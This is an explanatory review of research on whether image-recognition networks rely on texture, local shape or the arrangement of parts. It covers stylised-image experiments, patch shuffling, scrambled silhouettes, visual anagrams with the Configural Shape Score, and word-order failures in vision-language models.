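Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet was the cause, since BagNet had shown that local features were enough to do well on it. They made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an object's texture no longer predicts its class but its contours mostly survive. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture doesn't rule out a preference for shape.

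The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, though not to blur. Its top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 82.6%, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the stylised ones. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised top-1 accuracy from 76.1% to 76.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on the stylised images, to see whether small patches were still enough to classify them. The table gives top-5 accuracies for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

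| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

They concluded that stylising removes local texture and forces a network to combine information over long distances. The accuracy gap between ResNet-50 and BagNet-33 does widen on stylised images, from 6.5 to 30.1 points. But BagNet-33, which uses patches only 33 pixels wide, still had the right class among its five best guesses, out of 1,000 classes, for almost half of those images. Stylising evidently leaves a good deal of local shape in place, so a network with a high shape bias doesn't necessarily use the whole outline.

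### Scores of later networks

The low scores of 2018 no longer describe image networks in general. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) measured scores of 37.7% for a small vision transformer, 43.1% for a medium one and 53.8% for a large one, compared with 21.4% for ResNet-50. Even the large transformer's score is still far below that of people.

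Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested models pretrained on much larger collections of images. On the original cue-conflict pictures, three versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, preferred shape by a statistically significant margin. Only one of three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, did the same. All six models preferred shape on a new set of pictures that Kim and colleagues designed.

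### What the hybrid pictures confound

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding for ResNet-50. They distinguish preferring texture from relying on it. A network may follow texture when the cues conflict because texture is more conspicuous, yet depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. They also raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues ran the experiment.

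First, the textures contain other cues. A "chair texture" made from many chairs includes colours, contours and pieces of silhouette, so a network that answers "chair" may be using local shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that a texture can contain local shapes at a small scale, but the scoring counts every such answer as a texture decision.

Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object. In one image, clock texture fills the sky around an aeroplane. A network that pools evidence over all positions receives evidence for "clock" from the whole picture, but for "aeroplane" only from where the aeroplane is. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, which is consistent with the objection, while people still preferred shape. Geirhos and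 colleagues considered the images harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly.

Third, people answered by clicking on icons, which are small silhouettes and may have biased them towards shape. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and report the texture, and their answers still leaned substantially towards shape. The icons were on the screen in that control too, so it doesn't rule out their influence. But it would be surprising if the icons alone could produce a score of 95.9%.

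Kim and colleagues add that many of the hybrids are hard to read. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shapes and 0.29 on textures. They also object to the shape-bias formula, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at textures, even if it is no better at shapes.

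### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of making cues compete, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 50 images from each of 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Each image was 224 pixels wide and appeared in five versions:

- the original;
- cut into a 3×3 grid of squares and shuffled, to disrupt global shape;
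- cut into a 6×6 grid and shuffled, to disrupt local shape;
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, which blurs surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, to weaken texture;
- converted to greyscale, to remove colour.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any image. They chose from an alphabetical list of class names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. "Standard" and "modern" ResNet-50 have the same architecture, but the modern one was trained for longer and on more heavily altered photographs.

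| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and CLIP here is a vision transformer trained on images with captions. The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture and almost three-quarters when the 6×6 shuffle broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias, and that better training can greatly reduce their reliance on local shape.

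Some of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right class a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues counted the highest-scoring class instead, accuracy on the 6×6 shuffle rose to 36% for the standard ResNet-50, 67% for the modern one and 75% for ConvNeXtV2, about the human level. The standard network still did far worse than the others.

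The seams between the squares are a bigger problem. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams of a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% after the full shuffle, so the seams alone caused about half the loss. The modern ResNet-50 kept 55% and 34%, so the seams caused about two-thirds of its loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the seams alone. Burgert and colleagues note that the copied seams also interrupt some contours, and that shuffling always did more damage than the seams alone. Still, the 28% after a 6×6 shuffle can't all be due to lost shape.

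Modern training may also have prepared networks for this test. The training recipe for the modern ResNet-50 includes pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another and erasing random rectangles, which adds many artificial straight edges to the training images. Burgert and colleagues list this kind of overlap between training and the test among their limitations.

### Did the test remove equal amounts of shape and texture?

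When an image is altered to suppress a cue such as texture or shape, the loss of accuracy depends on both how much the network relies on that cue and how much useful information the alteration destroys. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that suppression tests don't separate these two factors. They weakened texture with blur and shape with a grid distortion, then compared the effects where both alterations left the classes about equally easy to separate. Under these matched conditions, networks relied more on texture than on shape, whereas the unmatched comparison had suggested the opposite.

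Jiang and colleagues didn't use patch shuffling, so their result doesn't directly overturn the numbers in the table, but the objection applies to those numbers too. Burgert and colleagues measured that the bilateral filter left about half of the texture in an image, whereas the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Even this comparison is unreliable, because their shape measures compare edges at the same positions before and after, so moving a square lowers the score even if every contour inside it is intact. The evidence therefore doesn't firmly establish that ResNet-50 relies more on local shape than on texture. It better supports the claim that the network can do without much of the fine texture in these 16 classes.

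Kim and colleagues' new benchmark gives Burgert some support. It presents shape and texture in separate pictures, drawn from classes that people and networks can recognise by one cue or the other, and scores how high the right class ranks among all of a network's answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49, essentially no preference, on the new ones. A balanced score on pictures chosen this way shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues, but not which one it uses when an ordinary photograph contains both.

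The answer also depends on the classes. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy much more than in the earlier test. On average, classes kept 62% of their accuracy after smoothing and 24% after a 6×6 shuffle. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Zebras, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape, and Farahat and colleagues had found much the same for zebras. Networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture than those trained on everyday images, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

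Relying on texture can help a network classify images. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) still treats texture bias as well documented. It compares an ordinary network with one whose filters cover wider areas, a change meant to favour shape. The wider filters improved accuracy on sketches by 3.1 points but reduced it on dog breeds by 26.5. Many breeds have similar outlines, so a classifier that neglects the coat loses much of the information that distinguishes them.

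### What shuffling does to a bag of features

Burgert and colleagues disagree with Geirhos about whether networks rely on texture or local shape, but their result is consistent with Brendel and Bethge's on the size of the features. BagNet, for example, uses local shapes such as a flamingo's beak.

It may seem that a bag of features should be immune to shuffling, and that ResNet-50's collapse after the 6×6 shuffle must therefore count against the bag-of-features account. But shuffling also cuts through features. Suppose a classifier scores every patch $w$ pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and someone cuts the image into a $g \times g$ grid. The share of patches that lie entirely inside one square, and so survive the shuffle, is

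$$\left(\frac{224 - g\,(w-1)}{224 - (w-1)}\right)^2$$

as long as the patch is no wider than a square. The squares are about 75 pixels wide in the 3×3 grid and 37 in the 6×6 grid.

| Patch width | Intact after 3×3 shuffle | Intact after 6×6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 17 pixels | 72% | 38% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 3% |
| 50 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Even a pure bag of 33-pixel features would lose nearly all its intact patches in the 6×6 shuffle, and the patches that cross the seams would supply misleading evidence. The standard ResNet-50's scores, 83% and then 28%, are roughly what one would expect from a bag of features a few dozen pixels wide. They don't prove that it is one, because the formula predicts how many patches survive rather than how accurate the network will be, and a network that did use the layout could have enough other evidence to recognise the images without it.

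People kept 97% of their accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, even though they can see how an object is put together. Pieces a third of the picture wide are enough to recognise one of 16 familiar classes without the layout. Tolerance of shuffling therefore doesn't show that a network is unable to use global shape. The 3×3 result does show that ResNet-50 doesn't need global shape for most of these images, so rejecting the claim that it is biased towards texture doesn't establish that it recognises objects as wholes.

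### Ignoring style without using the layout

The cue-conflict test has only two scored outcomes, and researchers often took a high shape bias as a sign that a network uses global shape. Wen and colleagues tested this directly. Each trial has three pictures: a photograph and two scrambled versions of it, made with the texture synthesis that Brendel and Bethge had used. The task is to pick the odd one out. A network's choice is the picture whose final-layer features differ most from those of the other two. People saw the pictures for 0.8 seconds and scored 85.5%, while guessing would give 33%.

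The standard ResNet-50 scored 69.4%, while the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which has a high shape bias, scored 52.6%. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues added stylised images to the ordinary ones during training, and the score rose a little, to 73.3%. In both cases, learning to ignore style did little to make the network sensitive to layout. Maps of the pixels that most affected the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet suggest that it learned to use small features that survive repainting. For an owl, it concentrated on an eye.

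Wen and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to put scrambled pictures into classes of their own. Its score on the odd-one-out test rose to 98.6%, but its accuracy on stylised photographs stayed at about 25%, compared with 52.2% after training on stylised images. The two abilities therefore seem largely independent. The 98.6% may be misleading, because a network trained on synthesised pictures might learn to spot traces of the synthesis rather than a broken layout.

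Vision transformers did not do better as a group. The medium-sized one scored 54.8% after ordinary training with labels, below ResNet-50, even though attention connects every patch with every other. The same architecture scored 93.7%, above the human score, after training as a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image from the visible ones. Wen and colleagues also tried to read each patch's position from its features. This became much harder in the later layers of the transformer trained with labels but stayed easy in the masked autoencoder. So training seems to matter more here than whether the architecture could represent the layout.

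The odd-one-out test, though, compares features rather than class labels. Scrambling a picture can change a network's features even if the network still classifies the object correctly from its parts. Measuring whether layout affects the label therefore requires a classification test, such as the Configural Shape Score.

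## Do networks notice how the parts are arranged?

To test whether a network uses layout when it classifies pictures, the right answer must depend on how the parts are arranged. The early experiments used silhouettes, which have no texture, colour or background, so a network that names one correctly must be using its contour. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported that networks trained on photographs become very sensitive to small variations in shape and account for many human judgements of shape. But a network could name a silhouette from its whole outline or from one distinctive stretch of it, such as the claw of a hammer, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the arrangement of the parts.

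### Scrambled silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to separate these possibilities. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16 with three more layers, on pictures of objects that people name easily even though the objects' usual surfaces are missing. The table shows how many pictures VGG-19, the better of the two, identified correctly within its five best guesses.

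| Pictures | Tested | Named by VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 20 | 2 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes on white | 40 | 20 |
| Red silhouettes on white | 40 | 9 |
| White silhouettes on black | 40 | 7 |

Recolouring silhouettes reduced the network's correct answers by more than half, even though the contours were unchanged. Baker and colleagues suggest that black silhouettes may be easier for the network to classify because they resemble backlit objects, which could have appeared in its training images.

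VGG-19's first guess for a porcupine was "bald eagle", perhaps because the edges of spines and feathers look alike. Its guesses for a bear drawn with straightened contours included "warplane" and "stretcher". It correctly named 13 of the 20 man-made objects but only 7 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues proposed that the network uses short stretches of contour but not how they fit together. That would make tools and instruments, which often have a distinctive part, easier to recognise than four-legged animals, which differ mainly in their proportions.

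To test this, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 classified correctly (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall outline but kept most of the local curves. In the other, they kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. Two groups of ten people also saw the altered pictures, mixed with intact silhouettes of other objects, and wrote down what each one was.

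| Silhouettes | VGG-19, among five best guesses | People, after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 96.7% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23.3% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 91.7% |

VGG-19's one mistake was close, since it labelled the scrambled shirt "sweatshirt". Rearranging the parts did have some effect, as the network gave the right label 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the silhouette was intact.

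The test with rearranged parts used only six silhouettes, and the way they were selected favoured the result. VGG-19 could name only about half of all silhouettes, and if it relied on distinctive parts, the ones it got right would be those most likely to stay recognisable after their parts were moved. The sawtooth result is also ambiguous. The teeth remove the old local contours but add new ones, and VGG-19 often labelled the images as curly-haired dogs. A network that used both the outline and the edge could make the same mistake if the false evidence from the edge was strong enough. Baker and colleagues discuss in general terms how information can be present in a network but overshadowed. They still concluded that the networks have no access to global shape, but six silhouettes are too few to support that.

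Silhouettes probably exaggerate how differently people and networks recognise ordinary photographs, because people seem to need the layout much more when they have little else to go on. Every participant remarked that the scrambled silhouettes weren't real examples of anything, and one saw "pieces of a broken guitar" in the scrambled violin. With unlimited time, people named 36.7% of the scrambled objects and 80% of the violins. People recognised the shuffled photographs of Burgert and colleagues far more easily, but those pieces still contained eyes, fur and spokes, whereas a piece of a silhouette contains a bit of edge.

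### Half-flipped animals

Rearranging the parts of a camel also breaks the contour in several places. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, altered animal silhouettes more mildly. They cut each one in two across the middle, flipped the lower half and joined it back on, so that a bear's head might face left above legs that face right. This leaves the contour intact except at the join. York University, where Elder works, publicised the altered silhouettes as "Frankensteins".

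People recognised the Frankensteins less well than the intact animals, but the networks were insensitive to the change. Modifications meant to make networks more like the brain didn't help, and no network could predict which pictures individual people would get right or wrong. In AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), Elder guessed that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

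Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that flipping half of a symmetric shape changes nothing, so a frog or turtle seen from above may be unchanged, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. A network that gives the same answer for a Frankenstein shape may also still detect the rearrangement. If a Frankenstein bear resembles a bear more than any other animal on the list, "bear" is the best available answer even for a network that detects that the legs are the wrong way round.

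### Sixteen pieces that make two animals

Doshi and colleagues avoided that problem by making the rearranged picture show a different animal. Each of their visual anagrams is a set of 16 square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it identifies both animals.

They made the pictures with a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by a text description. At each step:

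1. The model estimates what noise to remove for the picture to become a wolf.
2. The program rearranges the 16 squares of the same noisy picture, and the model estimates what to remove for this version to become an elephant.
3. The program puts the squares of the second estimate back in their original places, adds the two estimates together and uses the result to clean up the picture slightly.

After many steps, the same squares serve both animals. The descriptions asked for simple black paint on a grey background, so that the surface would give nothing away. There are nine animals (bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf) and 72 pairs. The Configural Shape Score, or CSS, is

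$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the model names both animals}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

A model that guessed at random among the nine animals would name both in one pair out of 81, or 1.2%.

A bag-of-features classifier should do even worse than that. It only adds up evidence from within the pieces, so the wolf and the elephant produce identical totals and must get the same label. At most one label in each pair can be right. The classifier could therefore classify half of all the pictures correctly and still have a CSS of zero.

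### Scores of 86 models

Doshi and colleagues ran the test on 86 existing models. The table shows some of the scores and the number of pairs each score corresponds to.

| Model | Learnt from | CSS | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | class labels | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet-9 | class labels | 2.8% | 2 |
| BagNet-33 | class labels | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | class labels | 16.7% | 12 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | class labels | 23.6% | 17 |
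| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 77.8% | 56 |

The best models came close to the human score. SigLIP's result, in the last row of the table, is the most striking because its image network has the same basic design as the ViT-B/16 that scored 23.6%, and the two are about equally accurate on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%). ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, as the bicycle classifiers at the start suggested it might be.

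The earlier view that networks ignore configuration fairly described the networks people were testing in 2018, but it doesn't describe DINOv2 or SigLIP. It is slightly too strong even for ResNet-50, which got 12 pairs. That is a poor result, but it is better than BagNet-33's four and the one or so expected from random guessing.

A network with a high shape bias, as measured by the cue-conflict test, does not necessarily have a high CSS. Training on stylised pictures, adversarial training and keeping most of a network's units inactive all raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the CSS. Wen and colleagues found much the same for stylised training with their odd-one-out test. Across all 86 models the two measures correlate at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Shape bias also rose consistently when Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture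 from the background of the cue-conflict pictures, which supports Burgert's criticism that the background had biased the test towards texture.

### How far to trust the scores

The test has only 72 pairs, so each pair is worth about 1.4 points. By the usual formula for a proportion, a score near 20% or 80% has a margin of error of about nine points. The five-pair gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 therefore means very little, but the 39-pair gap between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP is too large to be due to sampling. Doshi and colleagues later repeated the test on 1,440 pairs, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. The ranking of the models is therefore reliable, although a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the percentages stayed the same.

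A more serious worry is that moving the pieces creates new joins, and a network might recognise an elephant from a few contours that cross them, without using the whole shape. BagNets are a good control for this because their small patches can span a join. In a 224-pixel picture made of these pieces, about three-quarters of BagNet-33's patches straddle at least one join, and it still named only four pairs. But this rules out only features up to 33 pixels wide. The pieces are up to 64 pixels wide, so a feature of 80 or 100 pixels could cover the join between two or three of them and capture a complete head. A high CSS therefore shows that a network uses arrangements larger than a BagNet patch, but not that it uses the layout of the entire animal.

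The two pictures in a pair also don't give a network exactly the same pieces. Each picture is 256 pixels wide, but the network receives only the central 224, and the strip cropped from around the edge contains different parts of the pieces in each arrangement. Doshi and colleagues mention rotating the pieces at one point, though their formal definition only rearranges them. Rotating a piece would change its local features for most networks. Either difference could have helped a bag of features a little, but the BagNet scores suggest that neither did.

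A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the CSS depends partly on how well a model can recognise animals painted in black. A model that named each picture correctly half the time, independently of the other picture in the pair, would score 25%, about the same as ViT-B/16. Such a model's errors might come from the style rather than the layout. Doshi and colleagues reply that even models with a poor CSS can recognise single pictures from the set, so the unfamiliar style isn't the main problem. Reporting accuracy on single pictures alongside each CSS would show how much of the failure is due to each cause.

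The human score is only an approximate baseline. People saw each picture for three-quarters of a second, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose among nine icons. The icons could have biased them towards shape, as Burgert and colleagues suspected in the cue-conflict experiment. All the pictures show animals and were generated by one diffusion model, so the scores may not carry over to other objects, such as bicycles or typewriters. None of the 86 models is a current multimodal chatbot, which answers questions about pictures in words. Some of these chatbots use image networks like SigLIP, but a good image network doesn't guarantee that the chatbot's answers will reflect the layout.

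### Where the pieces come together

In a vision transformer, image patches exchange information only through attention, so an experimenter can block the exchange and see what stops working. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides the picture into a 16×16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one layer at a time, they let each patch attend only to patches within one or two steps on the grid. They also tried the reverse, letting each patch attend only to patches farther away. The class token, an extra unit that collects information from all the patches for the final decision, kept full access throughout.

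Limiting attention to near neighbours in the middle layers lowered the CSS sharply, while doing so in early or late layers lowered it much less. Blocking attention to near neighbours had little or no effect in any layer. ViT-B/16, which has a low CSS, depended less on distant patches. In a second experiment, the team blocked long-range attention in all the layers before or after a chosen point, in four sizes of DINOv2. The rest of the network was again least able to make up for the loss of long-range attention in the middle layers.

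The comparison between near and far is uneven, though, because the near-only condition blocks about 95% of the image and the far-only condition about 5%. With a limit of two steps, a patch in the near-only condition can attend to at most 13 of the 256 patches, including itself. Some of the difference in results must come from how much information was blocked, not how far away it was. A fairer control would block equal numbers of near and distant patches. The evidence on where in the network the integration happens doesn't have this weakness, because the same restriction did far more damage in the middle layers than elsewhere.

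Doshi and colleagues reached a consistent result with a different analysis. They measured how similarly each layer of a network described two pictures that shared the same pieces or showed the same animal. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces had the most similar descriptions. The animal began to matter just past the middle of the network, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces remained the main source of similarity through the last layers.

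Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Models See Wholes* that models with a high CSS do this by keeping information about each patch's position intact into the deeper layers, while using attention to add information about the patch's surroundings to the description of its content. A curved grey patch would then become something like "trunk, at the front of a large head". This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that positions are hard to recover from the later layers of a transformer trained with labels.

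The gap between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP shows how much training can do, but the way a transformer encodes position also matters. The ordinary ViT-B/16 adds a learnt code for each absolute location, such as "third row, fifth column". Doshi and colleagues tested versions of the same transformer, also trained on labelled images, that encode where patches lie relative to one another. One of these scored 38.9%, and four that use a method called rotary embedding scored between 48.6% and 52.8%. If the versions were otherwise trained alike, this change alone more than doubled the score, without captions or self-supervision.

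### Faces and the value of spacing

The spacing between facial features is useful to a network trained to tell thousands of people apart, but the distance between windows is little help to a network that only has to recognise a house.

Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested two convolutional networks trained to identify faces. They altered photographs of 48 women in one of two ways. To change the configuration, they moved the eyes closer together or farther apart, or moved the mouth up or down, until the difference was just noticeable. To change the features, they replaced the eyes or the mouth with another woman's. They then compared opposite versions of the same face, such as one with wide-set eyes and one with close-set eyes, and measured how much each network's descriptions of them differed.

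Both networks reacted to both kinds of change, but more to changes of spacing, such as moving the mouth, than to changes of features, such as replacing it. Strehle and colleagues found that the spacing changes were also somewhat larger in the raw pixels. But the networks amplified the spacing differences and left the feature differences about the same size as in the pixels. Although the two networks had very different designs, their reactions to the individual pairs of faces correlated at 0.92.

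This is good evidence for sensitivity to the spacing between facial features, which psychologists call second-order relations. It isn't evidence for holistic processing in the stricter sense, because a unit that covers the nose and mouth could respond to the gap between them without responding to the rest of the face. Evidence for holistic processing would have to come from something like the composite test, which uses mismatched face halves.

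Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, changed either the objects in a scene or their layout and followed the effect through AlexNet, two ResNets and a DenseNet. All four networks were more sensitive to the layout in their early stages and more sensitive to the objects later on. This is the opposite of the pattern in the face networks, which strengthened information about spacing as they processed a picture.

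### What networks learn when several cues are available

In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) trained networks from scratch on artificial figures composed of letters, which let them control every cue. Some networks had to rely on how the letters were arranged and others on local features. Those trained on the arrangement did better on rotated and resized figures, and on figures made of new features. When both cues were available in training, the networks relied mainly on the arrangement.

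Jarvers and Neumann (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*. In one of their image sets, two bars formed either an L or a T. The Ls were red or blue and the Ts green or magenta, so a network could use either shape or colour to tell them apart. In other sets, the direction of a striped texture took the place of colour. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two kinds of transformer all learnt the colour or texture perfectly. They did no better than chance on grey versions of the same shapes, and when shape and colour conflicted, they went by colour almost every time.

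The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on the competing cue. Jang and colleagues tested arrangement against other shapes, while Jarvers and Neumann tested shape against colour and texture, which are among the easiest cues for a network to learn. Jarvers and Neumann attribute this to the way training works, because adjusting the weights for one image also changes the network's response to similar images. Images with similar colours tend to belong to the same class in these datasets, so their adjustments reinforce one another. Images that a shape-sensitive network treats as similar don't group as neatly by class, so the network comes to rely on colour before it has learned much about shape.

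Their second experiment removed colour and texture, and the small convolutional networks then learnt the shapes almost perfectly. They stayed well above chance when the test images had colour again. Other designs did much worse, so some of the failures were due to architecture. Baker and colleagues had suspected that convolutional networks couldn't classify by global shape alone, even with training designed for it. The L and T results are only weak evidence against this, because a T has a junction and an L has a corner, and a small patch is enough to tell them apart.

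One modified convolutional network did learn something about shape even with colour present. Neighbouring positions in its activation maps compete, which weakens its response to uniform areas and strengthens its response to places where something changes, such as edges. After training on coloured rectangles, it classified 86.5% of grey ones correctly by orientation.

### More data, or a better task?

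SigLIP and DINOv2 differ from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in what they learn to do and in how many pictures they learn from, and researchers disagree about which difference matters more.

Doshi and colleagues think the training task probably determines whether a network is sensitive to how the parts are arranged. DINOv2 trains one network, which sees small crops of a picture, to match the output of another, which sees larger crops, so the first network has to relate a part to the whole. Training on captions may have a similar effect, because a caption describes the whole picture. Doshi and colleagues think that training a network to fill in hidden pixels, as a masked autoencoder does, is not enough. But a masked autoencoder did very well on Wen and colleagues' odd-one-out test. Filling in pixels may make a network represent where everything is, which is enough to spot a scrambled picture,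 without making its class labels depend on the arrangement.

Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, found that the amount of data matters most. Their first experiment used 11 quadrilaterals, from a square to completely irregular shapes. These shapes differ mostly in the relations between their parts, such as whether two opposite sides are parallel. In earlier experiments, people looked for the odd one out among such shapes, and their speed and accuracy measure how different any two shapes look to them. The team calculated the same kind of measure from the internal activity of many networks and correlated it with the human one.

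The best networks reached a correlation of almost 0.9. A symbolic model, which lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides, reached 0.68. All the networks trained on the largest collection, of two billion images, beat the symbolic model, while those trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images consistently fell below it. The size of the training set was by far the best predictor of the correlation. Transformers had a modest advantage over convolutional networks, but this disappeared when the comparison included only modern convolutional designs. The training method and the number of parameters had no measurable influence.

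That last result seems to count against the theory that the task is decisive, but the two studies don't measure the same thing. Pajot and colleagues chose, for each network, the layer that matched people best, and about half the time this wasn't the final one. The CSS depends on the network's answer, and a network can represent parallel sides in a middle layer without using them in its answer. Both teams also worked with existing models, in which larger datasets tend to go with newer training methods, and the largest datasets consist of captioned images. Training one network design on the same pictures with different tasks, and then on different numbers of pictures, would separate the effects of task and dataset size. Even the best networks Pajot and colleagues tested were still worse than people on drawings made of geometric shapes, such as a fish composed of an ellipse and a triangle, so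 scale alone was not enough to match people.

The kind of experience may matter as well as the amount. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) describes models that learnt from the visual experience of newborn chicks and human adults. By removing different kinds of experience from the training data, the study found that seeing varied views that follow one another in time drives the learning of shape. Someone walking round a chair, for example, can see which relations between its edges persist, which a single photograph can't show.

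### Separating an object from its background

To recognise an object by its whole outline, a network must be able to tell which side of an edge belongs to the object. Baker and colleagues suspected that AlexNet and VGG-19 couldn't do this, and that this partly explained why they struggled with outline drawings. VGG-19's guesses for the drawings included "hook" and "safety pin", as if the line were a bent wire rather than the edge of a solid animal.

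*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained a linear classifier on photographs to tell from a transformer's activity whether each image patch belonged to the foreground object or the background. The test pictures had the same outlines, but every region was filled with a random texture or colour. A patch from the middle of such a region doesn't show by itself whether it is foreground or background, so the transformer must have used information from elsewhere in the picture.

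All 25 transformers did better on these pictures than a rule based only on position, and several lost no accuracy compared with ordinary photographs. They strongly favoured regions surrounded by another region, and most also favoured convex ones, as people do. The evidence that they used parallel outlines was mixed, and there was no clear sign that they used symmetry. Symmetry is the cue that requires a network to compare two separate contours in detail, so these transformers seem to use some relations across an image but not others.

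Training mattered here too. Most of the transformers trained to recognise ImageNet objects lost substantial accuracy when the textures changed, while those trained to fill in missing parts of images did best overall. One recognition model, DeiT-III, lost much less accuracy than the others, so training with labels doesn't always produce the weakness. Information about the foreground was clearest in the middle layers, where Doshi and colleagues also found that the pieces of an anagram come together. But reading out the foreground from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it to name the object. The blocking experiments on DINOv2 are stronger in this respect, because interfering with the process changed the answers.

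### Captions as bags of words

SigLIP and CLIP each consist of two networks, one for images and one for text. Training adjusts the networks so that they produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. The image network can be good at recognising how parts are arranged even when the model as a whole is poor at recognising word order.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words, and What to Do About It?*, gave vision-language models a picture and two captions made of the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The models, including CLIP, were often bad at choosing the right caption. They also confused which property belonged to which object, and were generally not very sensitive to word order.

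The explanation resembles the one that Brendel and Bethge gave for images. During training, the model has to pick a picture's caption from a batch of captions that mostly describe other things. If only one of them mentions a horse and grass, the model can choose correctly without using word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that models could do well on standard caption-matching tests without using order, and that adding captions with swapped words to the training considerably improved their results on tests of word order. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, then found that many of the wrong captions in such tests were so odd that a language model could reject them without the picture. With more plausible wrong captions, the improvement from this training was smaller than it had seemed.

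The highest CSS values and the caption failures come from different models, so they don't prove that any one model has both traits to the same degree. But the models learn in much the same way, by matching images to captions. This training seems able to produce a system whose image network can distinguish a wolf from an elephant made of the same 16 pieces, even though the system as a whole can't reliably tell which of two things is eating the other.

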